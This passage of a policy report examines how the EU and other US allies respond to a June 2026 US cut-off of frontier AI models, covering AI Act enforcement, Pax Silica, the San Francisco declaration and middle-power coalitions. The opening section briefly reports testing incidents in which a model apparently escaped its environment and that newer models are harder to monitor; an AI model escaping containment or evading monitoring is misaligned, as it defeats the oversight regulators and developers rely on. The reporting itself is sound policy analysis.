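On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was time for the companies to "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model.

The AI Office sent both companies formal requests after finding the documents they had given it voluntarily insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot escape from. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.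 It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, so four months after it gained its powers it had not gone beyond the first step.

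Any case would depend on whether the Act covers what happened. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, and several lawyers think that puts them outside the Act. Bloomberg's sources said that the Commission might instead treat them as failures to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives that approach some support because it covers risks from a model's development. The exclusion is also a weaker defence if the model that escaped was already on sale in Europe.

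Some campaigners want the Commission to go much further. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, along with two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to back every enforcement measure, up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties now depend on what companies declare about themselves.

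European officials have gained some access to the models since June. ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency, lost Fable 5 in the shutdown but was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. The Act could explain this access, but negotiations with Washington or the companies' own decisions could explain it equally well.

### How far American rules differ

Relying on European law would be easier if American rules were moving the same way, and Virkkunen thinks they are. "The differences are not so big when we look at it in practice," she told Axios during a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina in September. She said Europe regulates in advance, while the United States reaches similar protections through state laws and court cases. Her American hosts disagreed about where policy should go. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, launched the Carolina Principles at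 the same meeting, urging governments not to create new AI rules or regulators.

*EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) gives Meta's August settlement with 51 attorneys general as an example of the American route. Meta agreed to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight and limit them to two hours a day. The settlement shows that American courts can change how a technology company behaves, but it has little to do with frontier models. It also came after the alleged harm, whereas Article 55 requires a developer to look for dangers beforehand.

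State laws are better evidence for Virkkunen's claim. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

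So the duties are fairly similar. A developer that writes a thorough safety framework for California has done much of the work needed to comply with EU rules, and the Illinois audits would be a stronger check than the self-declarations that worry European campaigners. Regulators' powers over companies differ much more. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, compared with the €600 million in the example above. The Commission can also demand access to a model's weights and take the model off the European market. Congress has passed no comparable law.

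Convergence would spare companies some duplicated work and give Washington less to complain about. But it would not protect allies from another shutdown, because the state laws deal with how developers manage risk, and none of them limits the federal government's power to bar foreigners from a model.

### Austria's offer to Anthropic

Austria tried to use European law to attract Anthropic. Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (28 June 2026) reports that Alexander Pröll, the country's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to Virkkunen proposing that the EU explore establishing the company in Europe. He suggested offering it "legal certainty, market access, capital" and compatible values. Anthropic had just lost its foreign customers for reasons it disputed, so it might well value a government bound by published rules.

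Pröll did not say how the move could happen and expected people to doubt it was possible. *Österreich will Anthropic in die EU locken* (2026) called the chances slim. Two days after the Reuters report, Lutnick withdrew the controls, which removed the most urgent reason for Anthropic to consider moving.

Toma objects that a company could move its offices and legal headquarters to Europe and still depend on American chips and cloud providers. Washington would need to control only one of these to keep its influence. Moving the weights of an American model to Vienna would also be an export under US export law, so the US government could probably block the move that Pröll had in mind. A European office that sold access to models running in the United States would leave customers in the same position as in June.

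Changes to the AI Act have also hurt Europe's reputation for legal stability. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2025) notes that France and Germany hosted a summit on digital sovereignty the same month. The European Parliament adopted the compromise text on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the European Union, four days after the American order.

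The changes took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules they postponed would have started to apply. Those rules cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, education, policing and credit decisions. Most of them will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. If the Frankfurt bank used Fable 5 to help decide who gets a loan, it would have 16 more months to prepare. AI built into products such as medical devices got an extra 12 months.

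The Omnibus did not change the duties for frontier models. *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses that the Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force and added two new bans, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that it gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. Still, the EU changed a major law little more than two years after adopting it, and a company deciding where to put its headquarters would notice.

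### What European law cannot do

European law can keep a model out of Europe but cannot make one available there, so the Commission had no legal means of restoring Fable 5 when the United States cut it off. The AI Act sets conditions for companies that offer a model in the EU but does not oblige them to offer one. Two days after the US order, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission was studying the consequences for European users and that such measures should not discriminate against partners, as APA's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026) reported.

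The power to test models has the same weakness. If an order like the one in June were in force when the Commission's experts asked for the weights of Mythos 5, Anthropic would have to choose between a European fine and criminal penalties in the United States, and it would almost certainly obey the American order.

Law does more to prepare customers for a shutdown. Under EU financial rules in force since 2025, banks must have exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions. A regulator could use those rules to ask the Frankfurt bank what it would do without Fable 5. The bank would then have to consider its options in advance, which might include an older American model, a Chinese one or having staff handle the letters by hand.

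Strict rules may also lead companies to release products later in Europe. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only in July, after questions from the Irish data protection regulator. That delay of nearly four months was much longer than the 18-day shutdown. In 2024 Meta withheld from European users its open-weight models that could interpret images, blaming regulatory uncertainty. Both disputes were mainly over data protection rather than the AI Act, and European data protection rulings have repeatedly unsettled transatlantic business. Fable 5 went on sale in Europe on the day of its release, although Article 55 of the Act had applied for ten months. The Commission could not yet enforce that article, so releases from August 2026 onwards are a better test. In September the Commission declined to say which versions of the leading models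 were available in the EU.

Washington may retaliate as well. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on exports of American technology and chips against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. That December, after the Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million under its rules for online platforms, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral as a possible target. The State Department then barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed those rules.

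The Commission has continued anyway. On 31 August 2026 it brought ChatGPT under the same platform rules, and it may soon open its first AI Act cases against American companies. It is less clear whether it would recall a leading American model, because European hospitals and banks would lose the model too. Tariffs would mostly hurt exporters, but a limit on American chip exports would set back Europe's plans to build its own models, because the AI gigafactories depend on those chips.

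## The case for staying with the United States and seeking guarantees

Allies can also stay with American suppliers and seek a promise that the June shutdown will not happen again. Europe is years away from a frontier model of its own, and its banks, laboratories and security agencies need advanced AI in the meantime. European laws cannot make an American company serve European customers.

Staying has done most businesses little harm so far. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, about a tenth of the time, between its release on 9 June and early December, and customers could use Anthropic's older models during the gap. If the bank in Frankfurt gave up American models to avoid another shutdown, it would have to use a weaker model every day. That would be a bad choice for sorting letters and flagging payments, though an army might reasonably make it.

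In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (2026), written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, Nick Reiners argues that the United States should offer the promise in its own interest. He calls European fears "overblown". In his view, the June order was a hasty reaction to a reported flaw, and officials used export controls because they had no other tool. A government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without ordering its most profitable companies to stop selling.

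He may be right about the motive, but customers lose access to the model either way. A government that acts hastily may even be harder to plan for than one that makes threats, because it gives no warning and makes no demands that an ally could meet.

The argument from American interests is stronger. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims to "ensure our allies are building on American technology" (quoted in Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). Reiners adds that Washington needs European help to loosen China's hold on critical minerals. Allies who fear a cut-off could turn to Chinese open-weight models, which he considers comparable in performance and much cheaper to run. The administration accepted similar reasoning about chips in 2025, when it relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia chips to China on the grounds that restricting supply would only give the market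 to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival.

For these reasons, Washington would be wise to give a guarantee, but it may not. Reiners himself thinks American officials want loyal customers while keeping the option of using their dominance when convenient.

### Being too useful to cut off

An ally with weak AI models can still be hard to bully if the United States needs something it makes. The Netherlands is the best example. Nvidia's suppliers could not expand production of its best chips without lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML, which use mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German firms.

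Supporters of integration want allies to strengthen such positions and use them in negotiations. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the US-led declaration on secure AI and chip supply chains, on 24 June. Sjoerdsma, who signed for the Netherlands, pointed to the country's "unique, leading role in the global chip industry", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026). He expected membership to strengthen the Dutch trading position. The government also hoped for more AI investment and high-tech jobs.

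The weakness of this strategy is that the two kinds of dependence work at different speeds. Washington can end access to a model within hours. If the Dutch government stopped ASML's exports in response, chip factories would keep using their existing machines until they needed parts, servicing or more capacity. ASML also gets light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate against the company directly. The June order covered Dutch citizens along with all other foreigners.

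Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, runs Pax Silica and thinks Europe is wrong to seek independence. According to Reiners, his blog post "The Digital Sovereignty Trap" dismissed Europe's plans as backward and counterproductive without discussing why Europe had made them. In a speech at the Hudson Institute, Helberg said that the United States must make "American-led systems" the "global default" and warned that opponents were using dependency "as a leash".

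When India signed the declaration in February 2026, Helberg said, "we say no to weaponised dependency", as quoted in Central Chronicle's *US says 'Pax Silica' declaration rejects weaponised dependency*. He argues for reducing dependence on China because a supplier may use its position for political ends. Europeans who lost access to Fable 5 in June could make the same argument about the United States. Helberg's defenders can answer that an ally with shared security interests is less likely to abuse its position than a rival is, which is a stronger reason to prefer American suppliers than to do without safeguards.

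Washington is also trying to sell allies more than models. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, describes a US government programme to build up a menu of "full-stack" packages, which combine the layers of AI technology in one offer. GPPi expects the programme to affect both Europe's sovereignty plans and the debate over access to frontier models. A package would save the buyer from having to fit the parts together. But a customer who bought chips, cloud services and models this way would depend on the US government at every layer, so it would need a guarantee more than the Frankfurt bank does now.

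Some governments are combining the two approaches. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at Canadian AI company Cohere, expects them to join Pax Silica, use American technology where possible and "build around" the rest, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Cohere sells technology they could use to do this, so it would benefit if he is right.

### Trusted partners at Evian

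G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 June, three days after the shutdown began. At the opening dinner, delegates and American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, discussed a way to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to three diplomats cited in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies, and another expected no statement on the subject.

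Exempting whole countries would protect every citizen and business in them, including those that Washington had never checked. If Washington instead exempted only a list of approved companies, American officials would decide case by case and could overlook a hospital or small firm.

On 17 June, G7 leaders proposed a trusted partnership to the heads of the AI companies (Sunniva Rose, 2026, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*). European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe."

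The talks produced no scheme. When Lutnick first eased the ban on 26 June, he approved a list of trusted organisations, but they were American. Lutnick had withdrawn the June order by October, so Reiners was overstating when he wrote by then that US controls on frontier models had "only tightened" since Evian. But allies still had no agreed exemption from any future order.

Other partners wanted a say in the controls as well as an exemption. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should be included so that everyone applied similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

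### Europe signs Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with seven founding signatories. By the end of June 2026, it included 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Canada, a G7 member, was not among them.

The EU had been divided about joining the US-led Pax Silica initiative. Greece, Finland and Sweden had already signed on their own. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands strongly supported joining as a bloc, according to NTD's *EU Set to Join US-Led 'Pax Silica' Initiative to Counter China*. The European Commission argued that coordination would create opportunities for European companies. Supporters also thought that Europe makes too few advanced chips to act alone and would do better to shape the rules from inside, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*.

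France was the loudest opponent of Pax Silica. It called the initiative an attempt to "colonise" Europe and said it contradicted the sovereignty agenda the Commission had announced that month. France and several other governments wanted to know who would run Pax Silica and whether it would limit the EU's freedom to set its own rules on exports and foreign investment. France denied reports that it alone was holding up the decision.

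France dropped its objections after receiving informal assurances that members would not have to copy American controls on chip exports, including those on ASML's machines, according to Reiners. This is the clearest concession Europe has won. ASML's machines are Europe's best bargaining asset, and a duty to follow American export policy would have given Washington control of them. But because the assurances were informal, France could not enforce them if a later administration changed its mind.

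Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital policy official, travelled to Washington to sign Pax Silica for the EU. Adnkronos' *EU, 'Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today'* (2026) reports that he left on Tuesday 23 June with a mandate from member states. His main request was a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and AI models, but he did not get even an informal one.

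On 25 June, with five days left in the ban on Fable 5, the Commission announced that it had signed the Pax Silica declaration. The timing made the refusal harder to defend in Brussels. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) nevertheless presented the step as a contribution to the EU's tech sovereignty, on the grounds that international cooperation would make European technology more competitive.

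Washington promised that Europe would not have to do something, but declined to promise anything about its own conduct. The EU had also given up a little bargaining power, because it had already joined when Viola's request failed and could no longer offer its signature in return for access.

### Waiting for Mythos

The Commission kept negotiating after the ban ended. On 1 July Regnier said it looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Anthropic planned to extend the project to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In the meantime, the Commission could already use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

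An EU delegation was also in the United States to plan a regular dialogue on frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. Regnier set one limit, telling Axios that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". This limit protects the AI Act, but it also rules out the concession Washington would probably most want in return for a guarantee, because American officials have criticised European AI rules since the start of President Trump's second term.

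On 7 July the Commission published a plan for defending Europe against AI-assisted cyberattacks. According to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026), the plan consisted mostly of recommendations and relied on negotiated access to American models such as Mythos.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The EU gained from staying close to American suppliers, because no European company could have given ENISA a comparable model. But three months is a long delay for a security agency, since Anthropic's first partners could have used that time to find and repair flaws in their own software while ENISA was still asking for the model.

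The access is also limited to one agency, ENISA, and one model. The Commerce Department can still restrict it, and nothing public suggests that ENISA has a right to the next version.

### The San Francisco declaration

In November the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a broader economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported on 12 November that EU countries objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate.

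The definitions were broad. "Sensitive technologies" included software, materials, know-how and the components and methods needed to make them, while "critical infrastructure" ranged from ports and energy systems to digital platforms, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese article based largely on *Financial Times* and Euronews reports. Some EU governments wanted more objective criteria because they feared that Washington could otherwise declare almost anything sensitive and press its allies to restrict it too.

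In 2025 the Biden administration proposed rules that sorted countries into groups with different access to advanced AI chips. Some EU members were put in a less favoured group than others, so companies in the same single market would have had different rights to buy chips. The Trump administration dropped the rules before they took effect.

The dispute over words had a legal side too. American officials wanted the text to use "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The AI Act defines duties for "artificial intelligence", so the Commission asked for a note explaining that the EU understood the two terms to mean the same thing. The final text has a footnote to that effect for some participants.

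Ten countries signed the San Francisco declaration on 15 November: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs, 2026; *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*; Bureaucracy Times, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

The EU did not sign that day. On 11 November, member states had authorised the Commission to negotiate, but they did not finish their internal discussions in time for it to sign. American officials expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to follow within the week. Ten days after the ceremony, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state-owned newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still counted only the United States and nine partners, and called the group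 "an exclusive small circle". The EU had therefore probably not signed by 25 November, and reports up to early December do not mention a later signature.

The declaration asks more of allies than it offers them in access to frontier models. Helberg told the *Financial Times* that its importance lay in members treating the security of chip designs, equipment and ports as a shared responsibility. The signatories planned five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security. Judging by these subjects, none would deal mainly with model access. The declaration also contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China, so its effect depends largely on what the groups do next.

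### What a non-binding declaration is worth

Under international law, a text is binding only if the governments that sign it intend it to be. The signatories of the original *Pax Silica Declaration* "encourage", "seek" and "intend", wording that shows they did not mean it to be binding. They "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, which elsewhere in the text includes frontier models. But the declaration does not define a trusted partner, set a deadline or name a body that could hear a complaint.

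The Pax Silica declaration does not change American law. The Commerce Department still decides on licences under the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts most of the department's decisions from the court review that government agencies ordinarily face. A British company that lost access to American technology could not win a case by citing Britain's signature on the declaration.

The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia had all signed before the June shutdown, but their citizens lost access to Fable 5 at the same time as everyone else.

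Because Pax Silica is not legally binding, it also cannot oblige the EU to rewrite the AI Act or copy American export controls, which is partly why France could accept it. If the EU wants a legally enforceable promise from Washington, it will probably have to make some enforceable promises in return.

The EU would also need its Parliament's consent to a binding agreement on chip supply chains. EU ambassadors classed Pax Silica as a "nonbinding instrument" and authorised the Commission to join without a parliamentary vote, which Marco Perugini criticises in *Binding Without Debating* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council of member states needs Parliament's consent to conclude a binding international agreement in areas where Parliament helps write the EU's internal laws. This rule would cover chip supply chains because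 Parliament helped write the European Chips Act.

Perugini accepts that the procedure was legally correct but objects that membership can constrain the EU without imposing any legal duty. He cites a proposed $250 million fund for critical minerals, a training programme developed with Stanford University, and the risk that companies and governments will treat countries outside the group as less reliable. Leaving becomes harder as these grow. He wants the Commission to publish an assessment of these features and consider reclassifying the declaration, or at least to let Parliament debate it.

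The ties are still fairly weak. In November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that Congress had approved any of the $250 million or that the State Department had spent any. Even so, Parliament would have had good reason to debate the question in June, when the EU was joining an American-led partnership on AI during an American ban on two AI models.

### What an enforceable guarantee would contain

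A guarantee would first need to take a form that the Commerce Department could not undo by itself. A letter from the secretary or a departmental regulation would be quick to arrange, but a later secretary could withdraw either. An act of Congress or a treaty would last longer, though both are hard to get approved.

Congress did something similar for defence technology in December 2023, when it told the State Department to exempt Australia and Britain from most licences for American defence exports if their controls were comparable. Australia made it an offence to pass certain controlled technology to foreigners without a permit, and the exemption took effect in September 2024, though it excludes a list of technologies. An AI agreement on this model might require Europe to match some American export controls, a requirement that France kept out of Pax Silica in June.

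The agreement would also have to state exactly what it covered. A promise about "AI models" could leave out updates, new versions or models sold through a cloud provider. The EU would want chips and replacement parts included, because its planned gigafactories depend on them.

An exemption for allied citizens would not have restored Fable 5 in June, because Anthropic could not have told a German user from a Russian one. A workable guarantee would probably cover whole organisations, as Lutnick's list of 26 June did, but include many more of them and approve hospitals, banks and public agencies in advance if they checked who used their accounts.

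The United States would insist on being able to act in an emergency. The agreement could allow that but require written reasons, an early meeting with the affected governments, and an end date unless officials renewed the measure. It could also require officials to choose the narrowest measure that would work. In June, for example, they might have blocked requests for help with cyberattacks but not the bank's letters.

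Finally, a guarantee would need a remedy. An independent panel could rule on disputes and award compensation, or allow the injured ally to suspend some of its own commitments. Trade agreements often work this way, but they usually let governments depart from them for reasons of national security. The United States has long maintained that each government judges for itself when the national security exception in world trade law applies. If an AI agreement had the same exception, interpreted the same way, Washington could use it to justify an order like the one in June, and the panel could not review that decision.

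Allies could rely less on such a panel by asking for a copy of the model. Anthropic could place the weights in a secure data centre in Europe, where an agreed operator would run them only if the service stopped. That would need an American export licence and would give spies another place to steal the weights from, so both the company and the government would have reasons to refuse. But it would keep the bank's software running during a dispute, whereas compensation would arrive long after the bank had found a replacement.

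## The case for middle powers acting together

The EU asked Washington for a guarantee in June and did not get one. Canada or South Korea, negotiating alone, would have less to bargain with than the EU. Supporters of joint action want such middle powers to share the cost of building AI and to negotiate as a group.

*Middle power AI agency*, published in September 2026 by Brookings, a Washington think tank, makes the most detailed case. Five American technology companies will probably spend more than $700 billion on data centres and other equipment that year. The paper argues that "scattered national projects measured in the low billions" will hardly change anything by comparison.

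It proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries would pool what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, and keep control of how they use the results. It does not propose copying the whole American industry. For example, hospitals in Osaka and Lyon could run the same underlying model while each kept its own patients' records.

The group would concentrate on AI for power grids, railways, ports, hospitals and factories, where American suppliers are less dominant. China is already strong in these areas and installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. The paper therefore proposes that members compete where buyers care more about who controls a system than about its price. For example, a regulator might refuse to let a Chinese control system run a city's water supply, however cheap it was.

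Public purchasing would provide much of the money. Brookings wants governments to commit part of their spending in certain categories to suppliers from member countries, and to open their tenders to one another. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so committing 1% would provide €20 billion a year, twice the public money planned for all seven gigafactories. Suppliers could borrow against those orders, as Airbus did when it was new. Gaia-X, a European project to link cloud providers, never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. It had no committed customers, little capital and no product that any one organisation had to deliver.

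Little of this would help the bank in Frankfurt, which needs a general model to read letters. For that, the paper suggests keeping open-weight models in reserve, which the bank could do without a coalition.

### Why Canada wants to lead

Mark Carney made his case at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, five months before the shutdown. He wants countries to avoid being "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). He prefers "variable geometry" to one fixed bloc, with countries forming different groups for different problems.

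According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, Canada has plenty of energy, public money for computing and a strong research community. Researchers in Toronto and Montreal did much of the work behind modern AI, but American companies earned most of the profit by buying Canadian start-ups and hiring the people. Canada is also in a trade war with the United States, and roughly 80% of its internet traffic passes through American territory. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, says Canada does not "want to be reliant on hyperscalers that are south of the border".

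Dependence on American companies will be hard to avoid. Meta has committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta, more than six times the C$2 billion the Canadian government has committed to computing. Newman (2026) argues in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that private firms, not states, are writing the rules of AI. The June shutdown partly contradicts this, because one letter from the Commerce Department overruled the company that made the models.

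### What the joint statements commit allies to

Canada has signed a series of agreements with other allies that leave out the United States. Most commit the parties only to talk.

On 8 December 2025 Canada signed a memorandum on AI with the EU, covering standards, regulation, skills and the adoption of AI by businesses. The two sides also promised to work on access to computing, according to Portugal Global's *European Union and Canada strengthen their digital partnership*. The commitments were loose, and neither side gained a right to use the other's models. In the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025), the parties "intend to" collaborate and "explore" research. The most practical item was a plan for exploratory talks on accepting each other's test results for products that use AI. If those talks succeed, a Canadian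 maker of medical devices might avoid testing them twice.

Canada and Germany went a little further on 14 February 2026, when they signed a declaration of intent on AI and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) lists secure computing, research and training as priorities but gives no budget or deadlines. Canada signed similar statements with Norway in March and Finland in April. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), ministers "committed to explore collaboration" on computing and frontier models.

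Such statements can still lead to investment. The February declaration named LawZero, a safety research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as a possible area for cooperation. By November both governments had announced that they would invest in it, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026).

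The broadest agreement is the Alliance for the Future, which Canada and the EU launched in Montreal on 30 October. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) promises more than twenty measures and says that Canada will become the EU's first "Associate Member", on terms the two sides have yet to settle. Scott's *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* (2026) found that only three of the technology announcements had gone beyond proposals, including agreements on digital trade and on cooperation between competition authorities. The trade agreement, which has yet to enter into force, would make it easier to sell services online but would not oblige anyone to supply an AI model.

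Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call of 9 November alongside ten companies, among them the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The American government did not. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) says advanced AI should be "widely available to all". The Next Web reported that month that the text set no deadlines, and nothing in it would stop Anthropic from having to obey another American order.

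### Shared machines and money

The third completed item from Montreal was Canada's entry into EuroHPC, the body that runs Europe's public supercomputers, as its 39th participating state (EuroHPC JU, *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*, 2026). Canadian researchers and businesses can now apply for time on a network that includes 14 supercomputers (McLauchlan, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, 2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called it "a compute power no one can build alone". Canada is also planning its own C$890 million public supercomputer, and Solomon is open to connecting it to the European network.

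Sharing machines helps if Washington limits one member's access to chips, because that member's researchers could use computers elsewhere in the group, but it helps much less if Washington limits every member's access. JUPITER in Germany, the network's leading machine, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, fewer than a third of the number planned for the smallest gigafactory. Loupia (2026) concludes in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* that Europe and Canada together still cannot match the data centres being built in the United States.

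The clearest case of joint funding is Cohere's merger with Germany's Aleph Alpha. The two companies agreed terms in September, subject to regulators' approval. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reports that Schwarz Group, a German retail company that owns part of Aleph Alpha, has pledged €500 million. On 29 October the Canadian government committed up to C$1.6 billion, or about €1 billion, for a stake. Together, the two commitments roughly equal what the five American companies spend in a day.

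As a condition of the Canadian money, Cohere must stay incorporated in Canada, keep a Canadian headquarters, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there and commit C$1.7 billion to computing in the country by 2030, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). These terms suit Canadian taxpayers, but a German ministry that relied on Cohere would depend on a company under Canadian law, with Nvidia among its investors. That would probably be safer than the ministry's current dependence, but it would not make the ministry independent.

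### What if allies withheld chip parts?

Allies make products that the American AI industry cannot do without. ASML's lithography machines are the best known. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. Japan leads in photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that factories use to print circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading AI processors, including Nvidia's.

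If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea jointly threatened to stop these exports unless Washington restored their citizens' access to a model, Washington could cut off more models or cloud services the same day. Brookings also expects Washington to consider tariffs, licence conditions on advanced chips, and pressure through security relationships.

If the allies went ahead, withholding memory would probably have the earliest effect. Nvidia could not finish most of its AI processors once its stocks ran out, perhaps within weeks or months, and the Korean companies would lose some of their best customers. The American firm Micron also makes this memory and would gain orders, but it could not quickly replace both Korean companies.

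Stopping exports of photoresists or lithography machines would hurt Asia most at first, because most of the world's advanced chip factories are in Taiwan and South Korea. Photoresists spoil in storage, so factories cannot store years' worth. TSMC and Samsung would have to cut production while American AI companies kept running the chips they already had.

Europe would suffer too, because its gigafactories have not ordered their chips yet. In a shortage, they would compete with American cloud companies that have bigger budgets and earlier contracts. A threat meant to protect Europe's access to AI could therefore delay its own data centres.

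Taiwan could do the most damage but is the least likely to join in, because it relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion.

So far, Washington has used these supply chains more effectively than its allies have. The Netherlands and Japan restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2023 after American pressure. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory made in South Korea and sold to China. American law also covers some foreign equipment that uses American technology, so ASML could not simply make up for lost American sales by selling more to China.

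In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that chipmakers in South Korea, another US ally, needed. The factories kept running, Korean companies found other suppliers or made more of the chemicals at home, and Japanese exporters lost business. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Woodward and Rogoyski expect American coercion to push customers towards alternatives in the same way.

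Brookings does not want allies to use these exports as a threat, and thinks mutual dependence should instead be "a reason for restraint on all sides". That seems right for open threats, but a quiet understanding among suppliers could still be useful. Washington would find it harder to pressure the Netherlands if Japan and South Korea had agreed in advance to respond alongside the Dutch. But it would have to believe they would follow through, which is difficult because they would also hurt themselves.

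### Britain, Japan and South Korea

The June order treated Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU alike, but they have responded differently. Britain, Japan and South Korea signed both Pax Silica and the San Francisco declaration, while the EU hesitated over both.

Britain has no general AI law like the EU's, but its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, some before release, by agreement with the companies that make them. Britain is also spending up to £500 million on a Sovereign AI unit to support British firms. In September 2025 it signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States, which put the deal on hold three months later in a trade dispute. Close ties with the United States have therefore given Britain early access to models but not a dependable agreement. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help other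 middle powers cooperate.

Japan and South Korea are hedging while staying close to Washington. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties for companies. Its government is backing Noetra, a project to build models for robots and industry, which has investment from 44 companies and organisations and plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. South Korea funds competing national consortia. The country produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to a count that its science ministry cites.

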